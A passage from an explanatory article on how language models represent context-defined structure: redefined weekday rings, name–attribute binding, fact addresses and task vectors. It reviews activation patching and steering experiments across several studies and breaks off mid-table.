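The work of Karkada and colleagues suggests another reason to read the plot cautiously. On the learned ring's second pair of waves, the days come in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. The learned geometry can therefore contain a smaller ring in this scrambled order before any context redefines the week, most naturally in the third and fourth components. If the redefined week happened to match that order, the plot would look the same even if the context had no effect.

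An exact match is unlikely, because this is only one of the 23 rings of seven days that join no usual neighbours, though others partly resemble it. Park and colleagues also measured Dirichlet energy separately in the two planes. As the context grew, the energy with respect to the new ring fell in the third and fourth components, so the representations in that plane were changing. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes neighbour mixing as a mechanism, which could explain this change, as it could the ring of unrelated words.

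### A new week stated as a rule

In *Context is King* (July 2026), David and Fomin told the model about a "REDEFINED calendar" in which the normal order did not apply. They listed the days in the new order, then wrote out the full cycle, returning to the first day. They gave no examples of the new order in use before asking a question such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?"

The experiment covered eight chat models: four Gemma-4 models, three Qwen-3.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model was given 36 questions per day of the week, using six phrasings, each with step counts from one to six. For each question, the vector was taken at the last token of the prompt, three-quarters of the way up the network. Averaging these vectors gave one centroid per day. The procedure was repeated with ten different scrambles of the week.

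To score the arrangement they used representational similarity analysis, or RSA, a method from neuroscience. It compares the measured distances between items with the distances that a proposed arrangement predicts. After mean-centring the centroids, David and Fomin computed

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \cos(\tilde{c}_i, \tilde{c}_j), \qquad T_{ij} = \min(|i-j|,\ N-|i-j|)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_i$ is the centred vector for day $i$, $N$ is the number of items, and $T_{ij}$ is the number of steps between days $i$ and $j$, going the shorter way around the ring. The RSA score is the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, which compares only their rankings. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and around 0 if they are unrelated.

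Three days are enough for an example if we place them on a line, because on a ring of three every pair is one step apart. Suppose the centred vectors are Monday (0, −2), Tuesday (2, 1) and Wednesday (−2, 1), and the order given in the context is Tuesday, Monday, Wednesday.

| Pair | Measured distance | Steps in the declared order | Steps in the usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday–Tuesday | 1.45 | 1 | 1 |
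| Monday–Wednesday | 1.45 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday–Wednesday | 1.60 | 2 | 1 |

The two shorter distances are between days one step apart in the declared order, so that order has an RSA score of +1. In the usual order, the two days with the longest measured distance between them are neighbours, and the score is −0.5. The distances of 1.45 and 1.60 are not in a one-to-two ratio, but this does not affect the RSA score. A high score shows that the days nearest in the declared order have the nearest vectors, but not that they form a neat ring.

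In Gemma-31B, the seven days scored +0.87 with the imposed order and −0.03 with the usual one. Months scored +0.81 and +0.05, and clock hours +0.82 and −0.05. The near-zero scores show that little of the usual ring was left at this token. The high scores alone wouldn't show this. If the two orders predict uncorrelated distances, a score of 0.87 with one allows a score of up to 0.49 with the other, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1.

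The other models varied a good deal.

| Model | Imposed order, days | Imposed order, months | Usual order, days | Usual order, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
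| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

Qwen-9B kept the usual week but adopted the redefined year. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 with the redefined order of the days. David and Fomin describe the effect as limited to capable models, but size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Gemma model followed the redefined week better than a Qwen model several times as large.

Two controls make it unlikely that the scores are an artefact of the method. When the same model read the usual order, the result reversed, with scores of +0.87 for the usual order and −0.10 for the scrambled one. David and Fomin also shuffled which day belonged to which vector 2,000 times, which keeps the narrow cone of vectors but destroys any order. For every scramble, the real scores in the two largest models exceeded nearly all the shuffled ones.

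### Could the ring be a trace of the coming answer?

The model prepares its reply at the last token of a prompt, so the position of the vector there may depend on the answer the model is about to give. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) found that with the ordinary week, a model's output probabilities form a ring of their own. The model puts most of the probability on one day and spreads much of the rest over the days next to it.

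The same uncertainty could produce a ring in a redefined week. Suppose that for "1 step after" any day, the model gives 0.6 to the correct day and 0.2 to each of the two days beside it in the new order. The overlap between two questions, calculated by multiplying their probabilities for each day and adding the products, is 0.24 if the questions concern neighbouring days, 0.04 if the days are two steps apart and 0 if they are three steps apart. If the vectors at the last token encoded only these probabilities, the imposed order would get a perfect RSA score, even if the model had only identified which days are near the answer in the list.

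David and Fomin partly address this with prompts that only mention a day or ask for a short story. In Gemma-31B, the imposed order still scored higher than the usual one, by 0.52 for mentions and 0.46 for stories, compared with 0.90 when the prompt asked for an answer directly. Some of the arrangement therefore doesn't depend on a question about the order. But the prompt still opened with a redefined calendar, and a model might well compute in advance what a question about it would require.

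### Seven days on a tree

David and Fomin then told the models that the days formed a hierarchy, with one day as the parent of two others, and so on down. The vectors lost their ring arrangement, and the distances between them now tracked differences in depth, with a score of +0.67 in Gemma-31B and +0.68 in Qwen-27B.

The arrangement also became flatter. As a measure of this they used the effective dimension,

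$$\frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If the vectors vary equally along $k$ components and not at all along the others, it equals $k$. In Gemma-31B it was 4.0 for the imposed ring and 1.8 for the tree.

David and Fomin rightly argue that a model that merely relabelled a stored ring could not do this. But the new shape is a tree only in a loose sense. In a faithful drawing of a tree, a parent is close to its children. In a larger tree made of unrelated nouns, they found that the model grouped items by level, with parents and children as the farthest pairs. There was some sign of the branches too, since items at the bottom with a recent common ancestor tended to be closer, but part of that came from the prompt naming siblings together. They don't claim that the vectors reproduce the whole tree.

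A smaller test gives better evidence that the stated relation matters, and not just which words appear side by side. In a plain list of days, the first and last are far apart, with no indication that the last leads back to the first. David and Fomin measured the distance between these two days in Gemma-31B as a multiple of the typical distance between neighbours. The ratio was 2.09 for the plain list and 2.19 when the prompt mentioned the two days together without relating them. It fell to 1.47 when the prompt used position numbers to state that the order wraps around, so that the two names never appeared together, and to 1.09 when the prompt stated outright that the first day follows the last. Qwen-27B responded much less, and the statement by position number made almost no difference.

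### The day's own token keeps the usual order

All of these scores come from the end of the prompt. David and Fomin found the usual order in the vectors at the day's own token in the question. The imposed order appeared by the end of the sentence.

A likely reason for the difference is how the two vectors start. At "Monday", the stream starts from that day's own embedding, and what early layers add about the usual week can stay there to the end. The last token is the same whichever day the question is about, so anything its vector contains about the day has to arrive through attention, and heads can copy the day's identity and its place in the new list without the other information about the usual week. Causal attention can't explain the difference, because the rule comes before the question and every layer at "Monday" could draw on it.

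This is relevant to the apparent conflict between the two studies, since one found that the usual order of the days persists despite the context and the other found that the context overrides it.

| | Park and colleagues | David and Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt gives the new order | Random pairs of new neighbours | A stated rule |
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Clearest in Gemma-31B |
| Position of the vectors | The day tokens | The last token of the prompt |
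| Layer | 21 of 32 | Three-quarters of the way up |
| Usual order | Largest two components | Score near zero |
| Imposed order | Third and fourth components | Score of +0.87 |

In these studies, the usual order is the stronger one at the day tokens. Park and colleagues also found a weaker new ring, which David and Fomin could easily have missed because their scores cover the whole arrangement and mostly reflect its largest part. The new ring may also have been absent from their day tokens. In their question, "Monday" follows the word "after" rather than one of its new neighbours, so neighbour mixing would not help form the ring.

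Reading position doesn't explain everything, however, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Park and colleagues' lists have no separate end of the sentence, so the model predicts the next day from the same day-token vectors that they measured. The usual ring was still larger than the new one in those vectors. That fits the explanation from the embedding, because each vector has to both represent the current day and predict the next. Llama-3.1-8B showed a new ring after enough pairs, but it showed almost none when David and Fomin stated the order as a rule, though they used its chat version. Nobody has yet given one model both kinds of prompt and measured both positions.

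### Replacing one day with another inside the model

David and Fomin also used activation patching to test whether the day's vector affects the answer. Suppose the new week runs Wednesday, Monday, Friday, and so on, and the prompt asks for the day one step after Wednesday. At a chosen layer, they replaced the vector at "Wednesday" with one for "Monday" from the same context. If the answer changes from Monday to Friday, the model has applied the new order to the substituted day. In a context with the usual order, the same replacement should give Tuesday.

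Over 42 ordered pairs of days and two scrambled orders, Gemma-31B answered with the donor day's successor in the imposed order in 100 per cent of cases. When the context set the usual order, it answered with the donor's successor in that order, also in 100 per cent of cases. Random vectors of the same length gave the donor's successor only at the chance rate of one in seven.

In early layers, writing the donor's vector one token away from the day still changed the answer, so a successful replacement in those layers doesn't show that the model reads the day at its own position. By about 45 per cent of the network's depth, only a replacement at the day itself changed the answer. Gemma-12B, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B passed the stricter test at this depth under both orders. In the smaller models, the replacement had an effect only in early layers, and in the smallest Gemma it produced the imposed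 successor in 90 per cent of cases but never the usual one.

David and Fomin conclude that the model's "map" is causally used and is "a computation, not a lookup". The experiment rules out a fixed table of successors in the weights, because the same donor led to different answers in different contexts. But the prompt lists the days in their new order, so a model could take "Monday" from the altered vector, find "Monday" in the list and copy the day that follows it. An induction circuit works this way and would pass the test perfectly without any ring.

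David and Fomin replaced vectors at the day's own token, where they had found the usual order, but the imposed ring is at the last token, and they never altered it there. The ring is also clearest in the upper layers, while replacing the vector at the day's token stops changing the answer at about 70 per cent of the network's depth. By the layer where they measured the ring, the last token already held the information about the day needed for the answer, so the ring could be a result of the calculation instead of a step in it.

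The models' mistakes also fit a lookup better than a map. Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B always answered one-step questions about the new week correctly. Over questions of one to six steps, their accuracy was 57 and 44 per cent when they had to answer at once, though they did well at every distance in the usual week. A model that could move around the new ring shouldn't do so much worse on two steps than on one. When David and Fomin told the models to write out each step, accuracy rose to 100 and 99 per cent. Each written day gives the model another one-step question, which it can answer by copying from the list.

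A second replacement shows that the number of steps affects the models' answers. When David and Fomin replaced the vector at the number in "advance 2 steps" with the vector for another number, Gemma-31B's answer moved by the new number of steps every time. They included only cases that the model could already answer at both distances, so the result shows that the model uses the number, but not how it counts the steps.

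David and Fomin acknowledge most of this limit. They write that their test identifies what the model reads and at what depth, but not whether the ring's directions carry the information. They leave steering along the ring to later work. Wurgaft and colleagues have steered a model this way for the ordinary week. They fitted a curve through the seven days in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B and moved the model's state along it from one day to another. Probability shifted smoothly from each day to the next along the curve. When they moved the state in a straight line between the same two points, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours.

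The natural next step would be to repeat the experiment with a redefined week, but a smooth result in a late layer would not show that the model calculates with a continuous ring. Gupta and colleagues argue that vectors in late layers translate almost directly into output probabilities, so the output could change smoothly there without such a calculation. When they repeated the steering in layer 2 with the ordinary week, the output changed in steps, hardly moving near each day and changing quickly between days. A convincing test would have to move the state along the ring for the redefined order before the model has computed its answer.

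### Building a new shape or rearranging a stored one

David and Fomin leave open how the imposed arrangement arises. When they used unrelated nouns such as "apple", "river" and "chair", a ring still formed. The model had no stored ring of these nouns to retrieve, so it must have built one from the prompt. With the days of the week, it could have built a new ring in the same way or rearranged the stored one, and their measurements don't show which it did.

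Their comparison of token positions suggests that the model builds a new ring rather than rearranging the stored one, at least in Gemma-31B. If the model had rearranged the stored ring at the day's own token, that token should show the new order, but it shows the old one. The model could still do some rearranging on the way to the last token. Comparing directions could test for this. A ring built from scratch should lie in much the same plane for days as for nouns in the same kind of prompt, while a rearranged ring should stay in the plane of the ordinary week.

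## Names and facts stated only in the context

A redefined week gives familiar words a new order, but other contexts supply pairings with no learned counterpart. To answer "What does Bob eat?" after "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear.", a model has to bind each name to its food while reading, as well as represent that the text mentions two people and two fruits. The weights don't store these pairings, and the next user may swap the foods, so the result of the binding can exist only in activations.

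### Binding identifiers

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models label each pair internally. They called the label a binding identifier. Alice and the apple carry one identifier, Bob and the pear another, and the model answers a question about Bob by finding the food whose identifier matches Bob's. They suggested that the model simply adds the identifier to the word's own vector:

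$$x_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_2, \qquad x_{\text{pear}} = g(\text{pear}) + b'_2$$

Names and foods have separate identifier vectors, $b$ and $b'$, and the subscript gives the number of the pair.

If this is right, swapping the identifiers without changing the words should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using text about people who live in the capitals of different countries. They estimated the difference between the two identifiers by averaging over 500 samples, then added it to the vectors at one country and subtracted it from those at the other. Accuracy fell from at least 99 per cent to at most 3 per cent. Swapping the identifiers on the names as well restored the original pairs, and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

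The identifiers also worked across tasks. With three people and three countries, differences between identifiers estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 88 per cent for differences from the countries task and about 30 per cent for random ones. The model had difficulty distinguishing identifiers that lay close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task that the model solved in another way, so the mechanism is not universal.

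*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) linked the identifiers to the order in which names and attributes appear in the text. It found a small set of directions that encode this order, and showed that changing activations along them changes which attributes the model binds to which names.

### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out how a model could use this order information to answer a question. In what they call a lookback, the model copies the same piece of information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside content the model may need later. The other, the pointer, sits at the token where the model needs that content, such as the end of a question. The pointer and the address match as query and key, so an attention head can fetch what is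 stored beside the address.

"Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs" studies Llama-3-70B with short stories in which, for example, Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model performs two lookbacks. It first uses the positions of the character and the object in the order of mention to find the position of the drink, which is second, and then uses that position to retrieve "coffee".

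The evidence comes from patching. The researchers ran the model on another story with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, where the correct answer was "tea", the first drink. They copied the vector at the last token of that prompt into the original run. When they did this after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but not the correct answer to either story. In those layers the vector evidently carries something like "the first drink", and the remaining layers look up the first drink in the story they are processing.

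### Order is unreliable in the middle of a list

These stories had only two characters. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) used lists of twenty groups, such as people and the things they love, and patched the last token's vector between pairs of lists designed so that different ways of retrieving an answer would give different results. In Gemma-2-2B, position alone determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers there came from nearby positions, so the position signal had become less precise.

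Two other mechanisms compensate for this. The lexical mechanism finds the group that contains the word in the question, such as "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer word itself, which causal attention makes necessary for some questions. In "Tim loves tea", the name comes before the drink, so the model can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, an earlier step has to produce a pointer directly to "Tim".

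Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They also fitted a formula combining the three mechanisms to Gemma's output probabilities. Its similarity to the real probabilities was 0.95, where 1 means identical. A formula using only exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. Much of the gap between 0.95 and 0.44 comes from treating position as exact, since a formula using only a blurred position scored 0.69 to 0.84, depending on which word in the group was the answer.

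### An address for each fact

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, an October 2026 study, examines the vector at the last token of the prompt, after the question. Zhou calls this vector the query state and proposes that, at a suitable layer,

$$h(C, q) = c_C + a_p + \varepsilon$$

where $C$ is the context and $q$ the question. The context offset $c_C$ is the same for every question about that context. The fact address $a_p$ depends only on whether the question concerns the first fact stated, the second, and so on, and it is the same in every context. The error $\varepsilon$ is everything else.

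A made-up example with two dimensions shows what this implies. Let the addresses be $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0, 1)$, and ignore the error. If the context about Alice and Bob has the offset (4, 2), the two query states are

$$\text{Alice: } (4,2) + (1,0) = (5,2), \qquad \text{Bob: } (4,2) + (0,1) = (4,3)$$

Changing the question from Alice to Bob moves the state by (−1, 1). The same movement works for "Ruby eats the tuna. Simon eats the guava." with the offset (2, 6). The question about Ruby gives (3, 6), and adding (−1, 1) gives (2, 7), the state for the question about Simon. If we put Bob's sentence before Alice's, changing the question from Alice to Bob moves the state in the reverse direction, by (1, −1), because it now goes from the second address to the first.

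Zhou checked both predictions in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. For 64 new pairs of names, the average cosine between the movement and the one measured on other names was 0.93, 0.88 and 0.92, respectively. Reversing the facts gave cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85.

### Adding the ordinal vector to a new context

The ordinal vector is an estimate of the difference between two addresses. To get the one from fact 1 to fact 2, Zhou asked about both facts in each of $N$ contexts, subtracted the query states and averaged the results:

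$$v^{1 \to 2} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{C} \big( h(C, q_2) - h(C, q_1) \big) \approx a_2 - a_1$$

The offset cancels because both states come from the same context, and averaging over many names and foods removes most of what is specific to each one. The main test averaged each vector over 128 contexts.

Zhou then gave the model a new list of four facts beginning "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and asked what Petra eats. Zhou added $v^{1 \to 2}$ once, at one layer, to the vector at the last token of the prompt, and let the model finish. The predicted answer is "amaranth". With only two facts, anything that stopped the model from giving the correct answer could produce the other one by default. The table shows how often the complete answer was the intended one in 12,288 cases per model, covering all twelve moves from one fact to another.

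| Change to the query state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% | at most 0.01% |
| Substitute the same context's state for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row is a practical ceiling, since it uses the exact state that the vector is meant to reproduce.

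In the grids and redefined weeks, changing a word's vector could have made a copying circuit look up a different word. Here the vector comes from contexts that contain neither Freya nor amaranth, so it can't identify either of them. It also captures more than the difference between two questions. Vectors that Zhou computed from the questions without any facts never selected the intended answer, and vectors from a bare list of the names did so in less than 4 per cent of cases.

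In a harsher test, Zhou replaced the whole query state with one from another context. For example, if the other context's question was about its third fact, the model answered with the third fact of its own context. This happened in 80.9 per cent of cases in Qwen, 72.0 in Gemma and 51.3 in Llama. As a control, Zhou used a state from a question about the same fact the model was already being asked about, and the figures fell to 1.7, 13.9 and 6.1 per cent. The transplanted state has the wrong offset, so later layers can often read the address without the matching offset.

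In later layers, the state begins to contain the answer. In one Gemma example, Zhou moved a state from a context where the answer was "baked trout" into a second context, where the first two foods were apple crumble and pear tart. Moving the state at layer 22 made the model output "pear tart", the second food in the second context. Moving it at layer 33 produced "baked apple crumble", which combines "baked" from the first context's answer with a food from the second context.

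### Counting facts or counting names

In a list with one name per fact, each name has the same position as its fact. To separate the two positions, Zhou gave one fact two subjects, as in "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. The query state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the address for the name's position in 99.2 per cent of such questions in Qwen and 96.2 per cent in both Gemma and Llama. Steering supported this result. An ordinal vector chosen by the order of facts selected the intended answer in 65.3, 34.0 and 12.1 per cent of cases, while one chosen by the order of names never selected the answer that name order predicted.

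Because each fact in the test still has exactly one food, the address could encode the food's position among the foods instead of the fact's position among the facts. That would fit the finding by Prakash and colleagues that the model first retrieves the drink's ordinal position. Testing a fact with one person and two foods would help separate these possibilities.

A single count may also be too simple when a text gives several facts about each person. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used passages with sentences such as "Sean, who hails from Phoenix, currently resides in Perm". In Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, they found one direction that represents which person a place belongs to and another that represents how the place relates to that person, such as birthplace or current home. The places form a grid when plotted along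 these directions, and moving a vector along either one shifted the model's preference towards the corresponding answer.

On a perfect grid, a step to another person plus a step to another relation should equal a single step that changes both. Zhou tested this with two people who each eat one thing and carry another. In Qwen, a vector for the combined change selected the intended answer in 68.5 per cent of cases, but the sum of the two separate vectors did so in 43.8 per cent. This difference is easier to explain if the model numbers the four facts in one sequence. Zhou's result may still be compatible with the grid Dai and colleagues found, because they built it from vectors at the places' own tokens, not at the end of the question. They also chose the grid's two directions to predict person and relation, so the plot would look like a grid even if other directions contained a running count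 of the facts.

### Learned addresses, temporary contents

In the grid and the redefined week, the context determined how the words were arranged. Here the addresses are arranged in much the same way in every context, and the context determines which fact each address refers to. For example, the same ordinal vector leads to amaranth in one text and guava in another. The weights therefore contain a general way of pointing to "the second fact", but the fact itself exists only in the activations for the current text, including the key-value cache.

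Zhou traced how this develops in ten copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers saved during training and published. After 5 billion tokens of text, changing the question from one person to another moved the query state in nearly the same direction whichever fact came first (a cosine of 0.98), as if the state represented only the names. By 42 billion tokens, swapping the order of the facts roughly reversed the movement (a cosine of −0.61). The model still answered only half the questions correctly, so addresses appeared early in pretraining, before the model could use them reliably.

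The steering results varied more during training. At one fixed layer, steering with the ordinal vector produced the intended answer in 50.1 per cent of cases after 210 billion tokens, 14.6 per cent after 3.9 trillion and 33.1 per cent in the released model. This is partly because the layers where a shared vector works changed during training.

Varied training data seem to encourage such a scheme. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch to match names with attributes. Swapping the binding identifiers changed the answer as predicted in 23 per cent of cases when the vocabulary had only five tokens, and in close to 100 per cent with larger vocabularies, presumably because memorising particular combinations no longer worked. A network without attention also reached 100 per cent, so the scheme doesn't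 depend on the transformer's design.

The learned addresses are not equally distinct. In lists of eight facts, Zhou found that the distance between the last two addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first two in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama. Steering was most reliable towards the first fact and less reliable towards the middle ones, and it improved slightly at the end of most lists. This crowding could help explain the blurred positions that Gur-Arieh and colleagues found, although their lists were longer and position worked well again at the end of them.

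### What Llama and simple sentences leave open

In Llama, substituting the same context's own state for the other question worked in 91.9 per cent of cases, so the query state controls the answer. The averaged vector often fails to reproduce the right change, so the 36.2 per cent doesn't mean that Llama uses fact addresses for about a third of its answers. Fact addresses explained 49 per cent of the variation between questions in Llama and only 29 per cent in Gemma, so the error term is clearly not small in either model. Steering worked better in Gemma despite the poorer fit, so the equation's fit doesn't predict how well steering works.

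Llama's addresses may depend more on the context, so that averaging loses part of them. Tests with whole states from other contexts support this. On the same prompts, transferring a whole state led the model to the intended fact in 51.3 per cent of cases, against 25.8 per cent for the ordinal vector. Between layers 17 and 21, whole states still worked in 30 to 36 per cent of cases, while the vector almost never did. Llama may also rely more on the name in the question or on a pointer to the answer word. Zhou's transfers can't measure those routes, because a pointer to a word in one context has no target in another. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 51.5 per cent, so the low figure isn't a general trait of Llama models.

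Most of Zhou's contexts are also lists of short sentences with the same structure, but Zhou did test paragraphs of 37 to 87 words with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between the facts. In these paragraphs, the ordinal vectors from the lists selected the intended answer in 44.5 per cent of cases in Qwen (compared with 80.5 per cent for lists of the same facts), 42.4 per cent in Gemma (compared with 52.2) and 14.0 per cent in Llama (compared with 29.3). The addresses therefore carry over to simple prose, though much less well in Qwen and Llama. Long documents have not yet been tested.

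Every fact in these tests also stays true to the end of the text. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which objects are put in boxes and later moved or removed. They found that models gather the relevant sentences when the question appears, instead of updating a running record of the boxes. When an object is removed, the model marks it as removed without tying the mark to a particular box.

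This shortcut causes predictable mistakes. In one test, the hat is in Box 3 and a later instruction is to remove the hat from Box 0. This should change nothing, but CodeLlama-13B left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. When an object was removed from one box and later put in another, CodeLlama-13B still left it out in 62 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 1 per cent.

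## Labels learned from examples, and the limits set by training

A model can use any pairing of names and foods in a prompt, because it only has to look up the pair there. When it learns a task from examples, the answer may not be in the prompt. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", the right answer is "Yellow", which appears nowhere in the prompt. The examples indicate which relation to apply, but the colour of corn has to come from the weights.

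### Vectors that replace the examples

In 2023, two groups found that a single vector can often replace such examples. Hendel, Geva and Globerson, in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models a prompt of this kind with an arbitrary last item, such as "Plum", and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" alone and replaced the arrow's vector with the saved one. Across 18 simple tasks, this kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with the examples, compared with 10 to 20 per cent with neither examples nor vector.

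The vector can also outweigh examples that are still in the prompt. Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of picking the last item of a list, then inserted the vector for picking the first item. The model gave the first item 78 per cent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, built a similar vector from attention heads. They shuffled the answers in the example prompts so that the examples no longer showed a task, then replaced one head's output at a time with its average over intact prompts. They kept the heads that did most to restore the correct answer and summed those heads' average outputs to get the function vector for the task. Adding this vector to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, raised accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent over six tasks. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8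 per cent. These figures count only questions that the model could answer when it had ten examples.

A function vector for antonyms triggers an ability that the weights already provide, rather than containing a list of antonyms. Success on such tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether a context can teach a model something that training did not prepare it for. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is simply a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt.

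A fixed vector also fails on some tasks that models can learn from examples. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, found that Llama-3.1-8B reversed sequences correctly 48 per cent of the time with eight examples, but only 6 per cent of the time with a task vector or a function vector. They trace the problem to the way attention works. If we divide a head's attention between the examples and the rest of the prompt, its output is exactly

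$$u = w\,u' + b$$

where $u'$ is the output the head would have if it couldn't attend to the examples, $w$ is the share of its attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and $b$ is what it copies from the examples. The examples therefore change the output by $b - (1-w)\,u'$. Because $u'$ depends on the question, this change does too, whereas a fixed vector is the same for every question.

The researchers stored average values of $w$ and $b$ and applied them to prompts without examples, which brought accuracy on the reversal task to 52 per cent. But they applied them at every layer and at all types of position, so the formula may not be the only reason for that accuracy. In Qwen3-4B, applying the stored values only at the fixed wording of the prompt cut accuracy on the same task from 39 to 8 per cent.

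### The task vector forms just before the answer

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked when these vectors form. Their prompts for three Gemma 3 models alternated questions marked "Q:" with answers marked "A:". They saved the vector at each formatting token and moved it to the same token in a prompt without examples. In most tasks, only the vector at the colon directly before the answer made the model perform the task. Vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect.

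However, once the prompt contained at least one full example, a linear probe could use any of these tokens to identify almost perfectly which of 14 tasks the prompt demonstrated. As with the grid of words, information that a probe can decode cannot always change the model's behaviour.

More examples generally produced a better vector, except in two tasks that involved counting the colours or fruits in a short list. The models improved at these tasks with more examples, but even after 32 examples the saved vector recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. When an answer had several parts that required different tasks, the vector before the answer mostly supported only the first part. Li and colleagues found some information about the later parts at the commas before them.

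The experiments replaced only one vector in one layer, so a task that the model represents across several tokens or layers would seem to have no usable vector. The counting results may reflect the method's limits more than the models'.

### Labels cut from the model's own activations

Antonyms and capital cities are familiar from training. In *Large language models reorganize representational geometry during in-context learning*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on labels that varied in how compatible they were with what the models had learned. This group, which is separate from the one behind task operators, took the labels from the models' own activations.

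Their main dataset consists of short sentences about everyday morality. For each sentence, they averaged the residual-stream vectors over its tokens at a chosen layer. They ran PCA on these averages and split the sentences in two along one of the components:

$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w \cdot h_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $h_i$ is the centred vector for sentence $i$, and $w$ is now the direction of the component. They used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. The sentences vary most along the first and very little along the 512th. They took one more axis from a classifier trained on the dataset's moral labels.

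The prompt contained up to 500 sentences, each followed by a 0 or a 1, and an instruction that described the digits as scores of the model's neural activation. It did not include the vectors themselves. Before each score, the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to 0 or to 1. The true score then became another example. The researchers swapped the two digits in half of the trials, so a general preference for one digit couldn't help. Since most components have no obvious meaning, the model could learn the rule only from the examples.

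The experiment covered eight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and used labels from five layers in each. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, but it rose faster and much further for components 1 to 8 and the moral axis than for components 32, 128 and 512. Accuracy for those three components remained lower even with hundreds of examples.

This task differs from the grid experiments, in which a context gave words an arbitrary arrangement, because the same sixteen words kept recurring there and a copying circuit could look up what had followed each one. To label a sentence it hasn't seen, the model needs a property that the sentence shares with earlier ones, and training has made some properties much more prominent than others.

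### What happens to the two groups

Xiong and colleagues also tracked the final-layer vectors of the sentences in each group as the number of examples grew. Each sentence's score comes after it, so under causal attention the score can't affect the vectors at the sentence's own tokens. If the groups move apart, the earlier examples must be causing it.

The sketch shows two groups of four points before and after a successful context.

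```
     before                     after

    o     x
                            o     x
o     x o     x           o   o x   x
                            o     x
    o     x
```

- **Radius** is the size of a group. Every point on the left is 2 units from the centre of its group, and every point on the right is 1 unit away.
- **Dimension** is roughly the number of directions in which a group spreads. It is two in both drawings, and would fall to one if each group shrank to a vertical line.
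- **Signal-to-noise ratio** compares the distance between the groups' centres with the spread inside the groups. The centres are 3 units apart in both drawings, so distance divided by radius goes from 1.5 to 3. The full measure also counts spread as more harmful when it lies along the line between the centres.
- **Capacity** measures how easily a flat boundary can separate the groups. No straight line separates them on the left, but a vertical line does on the right.

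To calculate capacity, one draws a boundary $g$ at random and finds the nearest boundary $v$ that has a whole group on one side:

$$\frac{1}{\text{capacity}} = \mathbb{E}_g\Big[\min_v \|v - g\|^2\Big]$$

Capacity is higher when the average correction is smaller. The table gives the changes in the models' vectors and each measure's correlation with accuracy, first for all eight models on the moral sentences and then for Qwen3-4B alone on five datasets.

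| Measure | Strong axes | Weak axes | Correlation, eight models | Correlation, five datasets |
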